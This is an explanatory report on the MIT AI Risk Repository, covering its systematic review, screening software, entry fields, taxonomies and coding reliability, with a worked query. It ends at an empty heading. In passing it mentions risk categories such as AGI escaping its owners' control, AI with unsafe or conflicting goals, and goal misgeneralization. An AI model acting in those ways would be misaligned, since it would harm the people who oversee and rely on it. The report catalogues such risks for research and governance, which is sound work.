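# The MIT AI Risk Repository: how a living database of AI risks was built, updated and used

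## What is the MIT AI Risk Repository, and why was it made?

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free public database of risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland in Australia built it by gathering published lists of AI risks, copying the items into one spreadsheet, and sorting them with two classifications. The database opened in August 2024. The current version, from December 2025, holds 1,725 risks from 74 papers and reports. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how they made it.

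The database collects risks that other documents have listed, whether or not those risks have ever harmed anyone. Its makers ran no tests on AI systems and recorded no accidents. The same risk can appear many times, once for each document that names it, so the number of separate risks is smaller than the 1,725 items listed.

### The three parts

The AI Risk Database is the spreadsheet itself. Each of its rows ties one risk to the paper it came from, with quotations and page numbers as evidence, according to the project's home page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

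The Causal Taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intended, and whether they arise before or after deployment (when people outside the development team start to use the system).

The Domain Taxonomy is a classification by kind of hazard or harm. It has seven domains, misinformation among them, and 24 narrower subdomains.

The team made two taxonomies because the published lists were of two kinds that could not be merged. The first version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a category such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", which describes how a danger arises and does not fit beside a narrow item like "Noisy Training Data". With two taxonomies, a user can search by cause and by domain at once. For example, within the domain of discrimination and toxic content, a user can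 add causal filters to separate cases in which somebody deliberately trains a system on toxic material from cases in which a finished system accidentally shows such material to people, according to the MIT Sloan business school's article *New database details AI risks*.

A source document is one of the 74 papers or reports, and a framework is the structured list or classification of AI risks it contains. An entry is one category or subcategory from a framework, copied into one row of the database. An example is "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information", a subcategory in a 2022 framework for language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. Coding means using written definitions to assign an entry to categories of a taxonomy. The coders went by the wording in the source document and tried not to guess what its authors meant. The makers call the repository a living database,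 meaning that they promise to keep adding material after publication. They have also promised to say so on the website if they ever stop and the repository becomes a static archive.

### Too many lists

Many lists of AI risks existed in 2024, but they overlapped only in part, and a reader who picked one could not easily tell what it left out. When the repository opened, MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, reported that the average framework mentioned 34% of the risk subdomains the team had identified. The most comprehensive, a 2024 study of AI assistants by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, mentioned 70%.

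The second of those percentages measures coverage of subdomains, although the laboratory's announcement presents it as showing that even the most thorough framework overlooks about 30% of the *risks*. A document counted as covering a subdomain if it had a single entry there. The team had also extended its taxonomy until it could hold the relevant items from all the documents, so it would be surprising if any one document covered all of it. A study of AI assistants, for example, doesn't need to cover every danger from every kind of AI. Still, the figures show that a company or regulator working from one list would probably miss whole kinds of risk that other authors had thought worth including.

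Inconsistent vocabulary made the comparison harder. Slattery and colleagues describe the problem with a term from psychology, the "jingle jangle fallacies". The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that one thing is two because it has two names. Their example of the jingle fallacy is "privacy". In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022), by Samson Tan, Araz Taeihagh and Kathy Baxter, the privacy concern is that a model may leak sensitive information from its training data, while in the study by Gabriel and colleagues, privacy means freedom from government surveillance.

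These privacy risks have little in common beyond the name. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on text that includes a hospital's records, and the chatbot later repeats a patient's diagnosis to a stranger. This is an accident, and engineers can make it less likely by removing such records before training. Now suppose a government uses AI to follow its critics from camera to camera. The system may be working exactly as the government intends, so cleaner training data would not protect the people it tracks. Their protection has to come from limits on what the government may do. Two organizations could therefore each report that they had "addressed privacy" and have no safeguard in common.

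The taxonomies classify the two cases differently. By the written definitions, the leaked diagnosis belongs in the privacy and security domain, under the compromise of sensitive information. Malicious surveillance belongs in the malicious actors and misuse domain, alongside disinformation campaigns. The causal codes would usually differ too, with the leak attributed to an AI system acting unintentionally and the surveillance to a human acting deliberately. A user who looks only at the privacy domain will therefore find the leaks but may miss the surveillance.

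A single framework can also contain double meanings. Hagendorff's *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024), a review of the ethics literature on systems that produce text and images, has one privacy topic that covers both leaks and surveillance. Hagendorff also observes that authors use "transparency" to mean both the ability to explain how a model works internally and the openness of the organization behind it. It is just as easy to find two names for one risk. Hagendorff's "hallucinations" category, meaning false statements that a language model produces inadvertently, largely matches the repository's subdomain "False or misleading information". Somebody searching for only one of these phrases would miss entries under the other.

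The repository's makers have less evidence of how much damage this confusion has done. In 2024 Slattery and colleagues wrote that the lack of a standard set of risks made AI developers "more likely" to publish incomplete plans for reducing risk, and they cited safety policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the 2026 version they write only that such plans "may" lack detail or address relatively few risks. They don't test in either version whether confusion over terms is the cause. Those company policies focus by design on severe dangers from the most capable models, so their narrowness could just as well be a choice.

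The case for shared terms is stronger where institutions have to work together. Slattery and colleagues cite the Trade and Technology Council, a forum of the United States and the European Union. In its joint plan for AI, the council called shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential" for making the two sides' approaches to risk management compatible. Peter Slattery, who led the project, told the technology news site VentureBeat, for its article *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*, that before the repository, researchers had to either spend a long time reading a scattered literature or rely on a few existing frameworks and perhaps miss something relevant.

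### What earlier reviews had covered

Most earlier surveys of the field were narrative reviews, in which authors discuss the works they know or judge important. In a systematic review, authors set and publish their search terms and inclusion rules so that readers can check and repeat the search. Slattery and colleagues found two systematic reviews of AI risks, each limited to one type of system.

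The earlier of the two, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021), covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as non-human agents with intelligence at or above the human level. McLean and colleagues searched three databases in August 2020 and included 16 articles, half of them philosophical discussions. They sorted the risks into six broad categories, including AGI that escapes its owners' control and AGI with unsafe goals. They accepted only peer-reviewed journal articles, which excluded the conference papers, preprints and books where much of the discussion was taking place. They also excluded work that dealt only with the narrower AI systems already in use.

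Hagendorff's review was much broader and covered a different area, generative AI. He analyzed 179 documents and identified 378 issues in 19 topics. He deliberately excluded arguments about older methods such as classification and prediction, so his review would not cover an unfair program for scoring loan applicants. The review of AGI would not cover one either.

The MIT and Queensland team set no such limit on the type of AI. Of their 74 source documents, 27 do not define which type they mean, while others deal with language models, general-purpose systems or AGI. Hagendorff read papers paragraph by paragraph, labeled the arguments and merged similar labels into a new list. Slattery's team instead collected existing lists, which is why they call their work a meta-review, and kept each item in its original wording. A user who doubts the team's classification of an entry can check the page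 it came from. Both earlier reviews are now source documents in the database.

The repository's makers describe it as, to their knowledge, the first attempt to bring AI risk frameworks together in a public, categorized database that others can extend. The claim holds best for the combination of these features, because Hagendorff had already put a large taxonomy of issues online and systematic reviews already existed. The repository was new in collecting whole frameworks, covering AI in general and being open to later additions.

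### What counts as an AI risk

To decide what belonged in the repository, the team adapted a definition of risk from *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018), written by an eleven-member committee of a scholarly society. They count something as an AI risk if it is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" and is "associated with" developing or deploying AI.

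This definition is very broad. It sets no minimum likelihood or severity, so it covers both student plagiarism and an AI-assisted pandemic. "Associated with" is looser than "caused by", so the definition includes harms that people do with AI as well as those that an AI system does on its own. It also covers development as well as deployment, so the electricity that a company uses to train a model is within scope even if nobody ever uses the model.

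Slattery and colleagues acknowledge other definitions of risk. Engineers and insurers often treat it as a combination of probability and severity. The repository includes neither, so readers can't use it to tell which risks are the most pressing.

The definition is wide, but it excludes some items. The makers applied it after they had copied the items out, and when coding for the Causal Taxonomy they set aside 87 of the 1,725 because these did not fit. One example is the topic "governance - regulation" from Hagendorff's review, which names no unfortunate occurrence because it does not explain how regulation itself might go wrong. The headline total still includes such items, which is presumably why the authors sometimes write of "potential risks".

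### The makers, the money and the paper

Peter Slattery wrote the paper with nine co-authors: Stephen Casper, James Dao, Jess Graham, Emily Grundy, Michael Noetel, Soroush Pour, Alexander Saeri, Neil Thompson and Risto Uuk. The project is based at MIT FutureTech, a research group led by Thompson that studies the technical and economic foundations of progress in computing. Noetel and Graham worked at the University of Queensland's School of Psychology. The other collaborators came from MIT CSAIL, the Belgian university KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies) and Harmony Intelligence, a company that tests AI systems for risks.

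Several of the core members trained outside computer science. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider FutureTech program that now includes the repository, Saeri has a doctorate in social psychology, Slattery has one in information systems, and Noetel has a strong background in systematic reviews. This probably helps explain why the project looks more like a health or social science review than machine learning research.

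Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, paid for the work. Slattery and colleagues state that it had no part in designing the study, collecting or analyzing the data, or reporting the results. They also declare that Dao and Pour work for Harmony Intelligence, which has an obvious use for a catalog of things to test for, as Pour argued when the repository opened. Slattery, Saeri, Grundy and Graham gathered and analyzed the data, and none of them listed the company as an affiliation.

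Slattery and colleagues released the first version of the paper as a preprint, before journal review, on August 14, 2024. That version described 777 risks from 43 documents, and articles that give those numbers are referring to it. The journal *Patterns* published the revised paper on March 30, 2026, with the larger totals and without the word "comprehensive" from the original subtitle. The database remains free to download, copy and use.

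## How were the source documents found and chosen?

The MIT and Queensland team found their source documents through a systematic review. In April 2024 they registered their protocol, or plan, for the review on the Open Science Framework, a public site where researchers deposit plans before starting work. Registration lets outsiders see whether a team later changed its rules. In 2024 Slattery and colleagues called the work a "rapid" systematic review, meaning one in which researchers take some shortcuts to finish sooner. The 2026 version describes the same search but omits the word "rapid".

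### The rules for including a document

The team wanted documents whose main purpose was to propose a framework, taxonomy or other structured classification of AI risks that arise in more than one place and industry. They left out papers that only discussed someone else's list, because they wanted to take each risk from its original source. The table gives their other exclusions. Its examples of medical diagnosis, unfair decisions, risk assessment and DALL-E come from Slattery and colleagues, and the rest are illustrations.

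| Excluded | Example |
|---|---|
| Lists for one sector or one location | A taxonomy of risks from AI in medical diagnosis |
| Studies of a single category of risk (rule added after registration) | A classification of types of unfair decision-making |
| Work on risk assessment, or on sources of risk in very abstract terms (rule added after registration) | A guide to how organizations can assess risks from AI |
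| Studies of one specific tool | A list of risks from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator |
| Discussions of AI's effects that name no specific risks | An essay on how AI will change society |
| Work in languages other than English | A German ministry's risk catalog with no English edition |
| Book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials and protocols | A doctoral thesis that proposes a new taxonomy |

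Some of these rules were meant to save labor. The team excluded work in other languages because it lacked the resources to find and translate it. It also left out theses and book chapters, however good their taxonomies, because trial searches suggested that these would add many results to read but few relevant ones.

The two late rules need more scrutiny because researchers who change their criteria after seeing some results can, even unintentionally, favor documents they already like. Slattery and colleagues disclose the change and say they made it to keep only the most relevant documents. The rule against single-risk studies is easy to defend, since the literature on unfair algorithms is large and could have dominated the database. But the rule disadvantages topics that authors mostly treat in dedicated papers. It would exclude a paper wholly about the welfare of AI systems, for example,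 so that topic can enter the database only through broader lists of risks.

Applying the rules also took judgment. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), by André Steimers and Moritz Schneider, was included despite the rule on sources of risk, presumably because its categories are specific enough. The team later added *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, although it covers one broad family of risks. The strangest inclusion is a 2023 report from the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore about a model for predicting credit risk. The team found no distinct risk categories or framework in that report or in an article by S. Sharma, so only 72 of the 74 documents supply entries.

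### The search

On April 4, 2024, the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. The servers were arXiv, SSRN, Research Square, medRxiv, TechRxiv, bioRxiv and ChemRxiv. The team looked for English-language records whose title, abstract or keywords contained at least one term from each of these groups:

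- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI"
- "framework", "review", or any word beginning with "taxonom"
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard"

The search terms are very common words. A review of how well AI predicts the risk of heart disease would contain a term from every group without discussing risks from AI. Three of the preprint servers specialize in medicine, biology and chemistry, and hold many papers of that kind. This is probably much of the reason the search returned thousands of irrelevant records.

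The same string could also miss relevant work because it lacks the terms "danger", "threat", "typology" and "classification". Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which became the starting point for the Causal Taxonomy, has "dangerous" in its title, but the string requires "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The team found the paper later by following citations. They also list "overview" among their chosen terms, but the search string they printed omits it. An expert suggested *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The string's wording may explain why the search didn't find either paper, although an abstract can contain a term that the title lacks.

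### How the software ordered the records

Two team members screened the titles and abstracts. To check that they understood the rules the same way, they first separately judged the same 23 randomly chosen records and agreed on 21 (91%). This is weaker evidence than it sounds because nearly all the records were irrelevant, and two people who rejected almost everything would usually agree even if they had different ideas of what to accept.

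The screeners then used ASReview, a free program that uses machine learning to change the order in which people read records. The screener starts by labeling some records as relevant or irrelevant. The program fits a statistical model to those labels, scores every unread record, and shows the screener the one with the highest score. The screener labels it, the program updates its scores, and the cycle repeats, a process called active learning. If this works well, the relevant records come up early and the screener can stop long before the end, leaving the lowest-ranked records unread.

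The two screeners began with 264 randomly chosen records, each screening 1% of the database results. Their first model combined TF-IDF with a Naive Bayes classifier. TF-IDF gives each word in an abstract a weight, which is higher if the word is frequent in that abstract and rare in the others. The classifier uses those weights to estimate how likely the record is to be relevant, treating each word as separate evidence. For example, "misuse" might move a record up the list and "tumor" might move it down.

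It is hard to know when to stop, because nobody knows how many relevant records remain. The team followed Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), who in *The SAFE procedure* combine several simple stopping rules so that reviewers don't depend on one. Screeners should stop only when all four of these conditions hold:

1. They have found every one of a small set of key papers, chosen in advance.
2. They have screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records.
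3. They have screened more than 10% of all the records.
4. The last 50 records they screened were all irrelevant.

The estimate in the second condition is the fraction of relevant records in the random sample multiplied by the total number of records. The databases returned 13,171 records, so if a screener found one relevant record in a sample of 132, the estimate would be about 100 relevant records, and the screener would have to read at least 200. The third condition already requires reading more than 1,300, so the second adds little when relevant records are this rare.

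Slattery and colleagues write that the four conditions aim for a sensitivity of 95%, meaning screeners find 95% of the relevant records. Boetje and van de Schoot more cautiously aim for a "reasonable percentage" of relevant records. They offer the 10% and the 50 as examples for reviewers to adapt, and acknowledge that they have not compared their procedure directly with other stopping rules. They also note that people who screen without such software typically miss about 10% of relevant records, so reading every record would not have guaranteed a complete set either.

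### The key paper that did not come up

The team had chosen four key papers: the article by Steimers and Schneider, the review of AGI by McLean and colleagues, the 2022 framework for language models by Weidinger and colleagues, and *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. When the screeners had met the last three stopping conditions, they had seen only three of these papers. The fourth was several thousand places further down the list.

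Slattery and colleagues blame "a bug with the model" but identify neither the fault nor the paper. There may have been no bug, because a simple model can rank a relevant record low when its abstract uses ambiguous or unexpected terms, as Boetje and van de Schoot explain. Their procedure therefore switches to a different kind of model after the first one has finished, although they leave reviewers to judge whether the few extra records it may find are worth the time.

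The team switched to a second model that used sBERT, a method that represents the meaning of whole sentences, so two abstracts can come out as similar even if they share few words. A small neural network then ranked the records using the labels the screeners had already given. The missing paper was one of the first two records each screener saw. They stopped after seeing 50 irrelevant records in a row.

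The second model found the missing key paper quickly, which is a good sign, but this is a test on only one paper. The episode also gives a reason to doubt the 50-record rule. With the first model, the screeners had seen 50 irrelevant records in a row while a paper they knew to be relevant was still thousands of places further down the list. They noticed only because they had chosen that paper in advance, and they could have missed a relevant paper that nobody had thought of. After the second model found the key paper, only the 50-record rule determined when they stopped.

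As a last check, the screeners reread records they had rejected, starting with those the program ranked as most likely to be relevant and stopping when they again reached 50 irrelevant ones in a row. This could catch relevant records they had wrongly rejected, but not ones they had never opened.

### From 17,288 records to 43 documents

The team also looked for documents in the reference lists of the papers they had accepted and among later papers that cited them. They sent their preliminary list to experts, including those who wrote the accepted papers, and asked what was missing. One person screened everything found in these two ways.

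The database search returned 13,171 records, and citation searches and experts added 4,192. Removing duplicates left 17,288. The team screened 7,945 of these and read 91 documents in full. One person did the full reading, and a second checked 10% of the documents, which would be about nine, and agreed on all of them. Of the 43 documents that met the inclusion criteria, 21 came from the database search, 13 from citation searches and 9 from experts.

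The team did not screen the other 9,343 records. These all appear to have come from the database search, since the team used ASReview only on those results. If so, the team screened about 3,800 of the 13,171 database records, or about 29%.

The screeners found 21 relevant documents and would have missed about one in the unread records if they met their target of finding 95%. If the ranking had been useless, relevant documents would be as common in the unread records as in the screened ones, and the screeners would have missed about 50. The true number is probably much closer to one, because the program put the likeliest records first and the screeners had seen a long run of irrelevant ones before they stopped.

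The larger weakness is that the database search produced fewer than half of the 43 documents. The rest came from citations and experts. Some of these could not have come up in the databases on April 4. The study of AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues appeared later that month, and a few others were reports from companies or nonprofits, which academic databases often lack. Others, including Yampolskiy's, were older papers on servers the team had searched. Either the search string didn't match them or the team stopped reading the ranked results before reaching them, and Slattery and colleagues don't say which.

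Later additions show that even the three methods together missed some documents. Of the 31 that the team has added since the first version, all on the recommendation of experts, eight date from 2023 or earlier. One is *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which had 164 citations by November 2025. Asking experts has filled some of the gaps, but it can also introduce bias. According to Boetje and van de Schoot, the specialists who helped develop the SAFE procedure warned that experts asked to name important papers may favor their colleagues' work. An expert whose own work is already included may be more likely to recommend a paper from the same circle than one from a field that the search missed entirely.

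### What kind of documents they are

The 74 documents in the current version are 26 preprints, 25 peer-reviewed articles, 15 reports and 8 conference papers. Preprints and reports make up more than half, so much of the material had not been through journal or conference review when the team collected it. Requiring peer review would have made the repository less useful, because researchers in the field publish quickly and many of the best-known lists of risks first appeared as preprints.

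All but five of the documents appeared after 2020, and the two oldest are from 2016. Twenty-seven don't define the type of AI they discuss. Of the rest, 13 cover large language models, 10 generative AI, 8 general-purpose AI, 4 AGI and 3 machine learning. The remaining nine use terms such as AI assistants, frontier AI or embodied AI, which means AI that acts through a robot or other physical machine. About half of the documents that name a type deal with language models or generative AI, so work on chatbots and image generators has had a large influence on what the database contains. Its coverage of systems that sort job applicants or set insurance prices depends more on the general lists of AI risks.

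Slattery and colleagues report that 12 of the first 43 documents had corresponding authors in the United States, 8 in China, 6 in the United Kingdom, 5 in Germany and none in Africa. Universities produced 26 of the documents, companies produced 11, and governments, international bodies and nonprofits produced the other 6. Five came from Google DeepMind, including three successive works led by Weidinger, so the 43 documents do not represent 43 independent views of AI risk.

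Sixteen of the documents were narrative reviews, six were systematic reviews and two were scoping reviews, which map the research on a topic. Most gave little detail about how their lists of risks were compiled. Only three explicitly defined "risk". Steimers and Schneider defined it as the impact of uncertainty on objectives, Tan and colleagues as the combination of an event's consequence and its likelihood, and Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

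### Is the collection comprehensive?

In their 2026 paper, Slattery and colleagues still call their search "comprehensive", though the same sentence says it left out taxonomies for particular domains. The word is fair if it means they looked widely for general lists of AI risks in English. They searched eight databases, followed citations and asked experts, and they have kept adding documents that others pointed out. But the first version was incomplete even by that measure, because it missed eight older documents that were added later.

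The word is misleading if readers take it to cover all known risks from AI. Suppose radiologists publish a list of risks for medical imaging, including a diagnostic program that misses tumors when a hospital changes its scanner. The rule against single-sector lists would exclude their document. The repository has a subdomain for systems that perform unreliably when conditions change, but a hospital could search all 1,725 entries without finding the specific problem with the scanner. Slattery and colleagues suggest that people working in a narrow field such as medical diagnostics may be better served by a taxonomy made for it.

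## What does an entry contain, and how do you search the data?

After the team accepted a source document, one member copied its risks into the AI Risk Database, filling in the same fields for every row.

### One entry, field by field

Weidinger's 2022 framework for language models groups risks into six areas. The second, "Information Hazards", includes the leaking of private training data. PromptRiskDB, an outside website that republishes the repository's data, shows most of the entry for this risk on its page *Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information*. The table below adds the source details and page number, which are also in the template that Slattery and colleagues used to copy risks.

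| Field | Content of this entry |
|---|---|
| Source document | *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, Weidinger and colleagues, 2022, from the proceedings of a computing conference |
| Risk category | Risk area 2: Information Hazards |
| Risk subcategory | Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information |
| Description | A sentence from the paper that begins "A LM can 'remember' and leak private data" (LM means language model) |
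| Page number | The page where the quotation appears |
| Entity | AI |
| Intent | Unintentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment |
| Domain | Privacy & Security |
| Subdomain | Compromise of privacy by leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information |

The first five fields come from the source document. The last five are codes that a member of the MIT and Queensland team chose, so anyone who quotes the entry should not attribute them to Weidinger and colleagues. The quoted sentence does not mention intentions or deployment. Treating such a leak as an accident that happens once people are using the model is reasonable, but it is still an interpretation. The coders' rule against guessing what authors meant can limit interpretation but not eliminate it.

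The web address of the PromptRiskDB page contains the number 16-02-01. Weidinger's framework is document 16 in Slattery and colleagues' list, so the number seems to stand for that document, its second category and the first subcategory in that category. A number like this makes it easy to refer to one of the 1,725 entries.

### The authors' words and structure

Slattery and colleagues copied each risk's name, description and grouping from its source. They based this rule on grounded theory, a tradition in qualitative research of building categories from the material instead of imposing one's own. In this entry they even kept a reference number, 34, at the end of the description, and a reader has to open Weidinger's paper to find out which work it refers to.

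A category and its subcategories have separate rows, so "Information Hazards" is one entry and the leaking of sensitive information is another. This preserves general statements that no subcategory repeats, but a search can return both a broad risk and its subcategories. Sources that divide their subject more finely also have more entries. By PromptRiskDB's count, the privacy subdomain has 76 entries, of which eight come from IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* and four from a 2021 framework by Weidinger and colleagues.

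One of those four, PromptRiskDB's *Compromising privacy by leaking private infiormation*, describes nearly the same risk as the 2022 entry. Its description starts with a model that reveals true facts about a person, then lists memorized training data as one possible cause. The MIT and Queensland team kept both entries, so a user can compare the two wordings.

The misspelling "infiormation" in that title could have come from the paper, the database or the outside copy. Searching for long phrases is risky because an error like this can hide an entry. A title search for "leaking private information" would miss this one, while "leak" or "privacy" would find it.

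### Entries without codes

The team coded 1,480 of the 1,725 entries (86%) with the Causal Taxonomy and 1,506 (87%) with the Domain Taxonomy, leaving 245 without causal codes and 219 without a domain. Slattery and colleagues say that 136 entries were too vague to code and that 87 did not meet their definition of a risk. Those reasons account for 223 entries, so the other 22 without causal codes are unexplained.

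The uncoded entries remain in the data. PromptRiskDB's *AI Risks* shows them labelled "X.1 > Excluded" in place of a subdomain and "4 - Not coded" in place of a causal code. Two examples are "Impacts of AI (Financial Impacts)" and "Impacts of AI (Physical)". Their titles name areas AI might affect, but not what might go wrong.

Some entries have codes from only one taxonomy. "Deployment (Model Release)" has a timing code but no subdomain. One entry from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a source document about real incidents, is in the privacy subdomain but has no code for intent or timing. Some of the 22 unexplained entries may also have codes from only one taxonomy. The team set aside 223 entries as vague or not risks, but only 219 entries lack a domain, so at least four of the 223 must have one.

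A few entries have a domain but no specific subdomain. For example, the team placed "Democratizing access to dual-use technologies" under 4.0, a general heading for malicious use that is not one of the 24 subdomains. Someone who selects the three subdomains on malicious actors will miss this entry, so filtering by the domain column is a safer way to search a whole domain.

Coders use the causal code "Other" when a description is ambiguous or fits more than one option, whereas "Not coded" means they did not classify the entry. The two source documents that supplied no entries still count toward the total of 74, but Slattery and colleagues leave them out when calculating how many documents cover each domain.

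### One coder for each entry

Five of the paper's authors copied out the risks and three assigned the codes. The team first tried the copying template on randomly chosen articles and revised it over several rounds. Each person then worked alone and took difficult cases to the group. Since the second version, one person has both copied out and coded the risks in new documents, referring unclear ones to the core team, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024).

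Group discussion can only correct problems that somebody notices. A coder who hesitates between two categories will probably ask for advice, but one who confidently chooses the wrong category or accidentally skips a line in a long list of risks will not. Researchers usually catch such mistakes by having two people do the same work separately and comparing the results. The team did this for part of its screening, but not when copying or coding the risks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that working in duplicate would have reduced the risk of bias and error.

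A second coder might classify the entry "Goal misgeneralization" differently. The term describes an AI system that learns a goal which fits its training but makes it behave wrongly in new situations. The definition of subdomain 7.1, on AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, mentions goal misgeneralization, but PromptRiskDB lists the entry under subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. The wording of the source document may justify this, since a system that goes wrong in new situations does lack robustness. But a user who filters for 7.1 will not see the entry.

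Slattery and colleagues have also not formally tested whether people outside the team would assign the same codes. In such a test, outsiders would code a sample of entries using only the written definitions, and the researchers would measure how often the codes matched.

The simple percentage of agreement would not be enough, because coders sometimes agree by luck. The team coded the timing of 62% of entries as post-deployment, 13% as pre-deployment and 25% as "Other". Two people who assigned these codes at random in the same proportions would agree on 0.62² + 0.13² + 0.25², or about 46% of entries. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

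kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agreed on the timing of 80% of entries, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.63. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Even a low error rate can make a search miss many entries when a user combines several filters. Suppose each code is right 90% of the time and mistakes are independent. A search by subdomain, entity, intent and timing finds an entry only if all four codes are right, so it would find 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the entries it should and miss about a third. Nobody has measured the real error rate, so a filtered list is a good place to start reading, but a risk's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is absent from the literature.

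The missing test also matters to organizations that use the taxonomies to classify their own risks. Two departments of one company could read the same definitions and classify the same risk differently. It would help them to code a few examples separately and compare their answers before they start.

### Where to find the data

The quickest way to look at the entries is the preview on the project's website. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests searching for a causal code such as "pre-deployment" or a topic such as "fraud". In the September 2024 version of the Initiative's site, *What are the risks from Artificial Intelligence?*, the search box looked for exact text in certain fields, so it did not find synonyms.

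The full spreadsheet is better for anything more than browsing. The website links to copies on Google Sheets and Microsoft OneDrive. The cover page of the first Google version, by Slattery and colleagues, has a link for making a personal copy, in which users can sort the rows and add columns. A company could add a column that records whether each risk applies to its product.

That first spreadsheet also has tabs for the two taxonomies, an explanation of the database, statistics, the documents included and the documents under consideration. The team publicly records which suggested documents it has accepted and rejected, so a user who can't find a well-known framework can check whether the team has considered it.

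Slattery and colleagues have also deposited their data on the Open Science Framework, where they registered their plan for the review. The deposit has a DOI, a permanent identifier that keeps working if the web address changes, so it is useful for academic citations.

The AI Risk Navigator, a newer web tool, covers the repository and the initiative's other datasets. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes filterable cards, a full page for each record and a search that matches meaning as well as keywords. Searching by meaning should help with the problem of synonyms. When the tool came out in April 2026, its makers were still working on downloadable data with codebooks (guides to what each field contains), so the spreadsheet was still the better choice for counting or analyzing entries.

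The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes its data under the Creative Commons license CC BY 4.0 unless otherwise noted. The license lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the material, even commercially, if they credit the creators, link to the license and indicate any changes. But the creators can only license rights they hold, and the descriptions are quotations from other people's papers. Anyone who wants to republish many of them should also check the terms of those papers.

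### A worked query

Suppose a company that runs a chatbot wants to know how researchers have described accidental leaks of private data by AI systems already in use. It can copy the spreadsheet, open the database tab and filter four columns one at a time. The table shows roughly how many entries remain after each filter.

| Filter added | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Subdomain: compromise of privacy | 76 |
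| Entity: AI | about 46 |
| Intent: Unintentional | about 32 |
| Timing: Post-deployment | about 20 |

The count of 76 comes from PromptRiskDB. The next two figures are based on percentages from Slattery and colleagues, who report that 60% of the entries in this subdomain have AI as the cause and 42% are both AI-caused and unintentional.

The last figure is a rougher estimate. PromptRiskDB lists intent and timing for 50 of the 76 entries, in alphabetical order of source document. Of these, 29 are unintentional, and 18 of the 29 are also post-deployment. If the AI-caused entries follow the same pattern, about 20 of the 32 will remain. The entry from Weidinger's 2022 framework will be one of them. Without the subdomain filter, the three causal filters would return roughly 200 entries, or about 14% of those with causal codes.

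Choosing a subdomain by name is best, because the paper and the project's website don't always use the same numbers. In the paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud and scams, but the website has them the other way around, so a user who relies on the number could study the wrong risk.

The company should look beyond these 20 or so entries, because the query misses some that concern privacy. For example, it leaves out Hagendorff's broad privacy topic, because its intent and timing codes are both "Other". It also leaves out the privacy entry from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that has no code for intent or timing.

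Other relevant entries may be in a different subdomain, because the coders put each entry only in the one that fitted best. If a source document describes an attacker who extracts private data from a model, a coder might reasonably choose the subdomain on security attacks. To find many of these cases, the company can first add "Other" and "Not coded" to the three causal filters and read what appears. It can then clear all the filters and search the descriptions for words such as "leak", "personal data" and "memor", which matches "memorize", "memorise" and "memory".

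### Recording the version

Anyone who publishes a number from the database should say which version it came from, because the team adds documents and can revise the taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly instructs AI assistants to check the project's own pages before giving exact counts or version numbers, and to prefer those pages to outside copies. For example, PromptRiskDB includes documents that the team first added in version 4, but it lists 1,686 entries instead of 1,725.

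The cover page of the first spreadsheet is marked "Updated: June 2024", although the repository did not open until August, so a date alone can be misleading. The page also labels both taxonomies "v0.1". The current version is easier to identify because MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), which announced it on December 4, 2025, calls it Version 4. The update gives the total only as "over 1,700".

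A useful record therefore includes the version number, the download date, the number of entries in the file and whether it came from Google Sheets, OneDrive or the Open Science Framework. For a query, it should also list every filter by name and the number of entries returned. Users should keep the file too. If somebody repeats the query a year later and gets 25 entries instead of 20, they can compare the two files to see whether the team added new documents or changed the codes of old entries.

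## How does the Causal Taxonomy sort risks?

The Causal Taxonomy classifies each coded entry by Entity, Intent and Timing. The MIT and Queensland team adapted it from a short paper on how AI systems could become dangerous, and some of its weaknesses come from that paper.

### Why one taxonomy was not enough

Slattery and colleagues found two kinds of list that they could not merge, which they call high-level and mid-level frameworks. High-level frameworks, such as Critch and Russell's TASRA, describe how, when or why a risk arises. Mid-level frameworks, such as the one Weidinger and colleagues published in 2021, list particular hazards and harms without exploring their causes.

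If the team had sorted everything by cause, a category for human mistakes might have held a biased hiring program, a chatbot that leaks private data and a faulty weapon. Somebody looking for privacy risks would have had to read about all three. Sorting everything by harm would have left no obvious place for a high-level category such as "Diffusion of responsibility", because unclear responsibility can lead to almost any harm.

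### Best-fit framework synthesis

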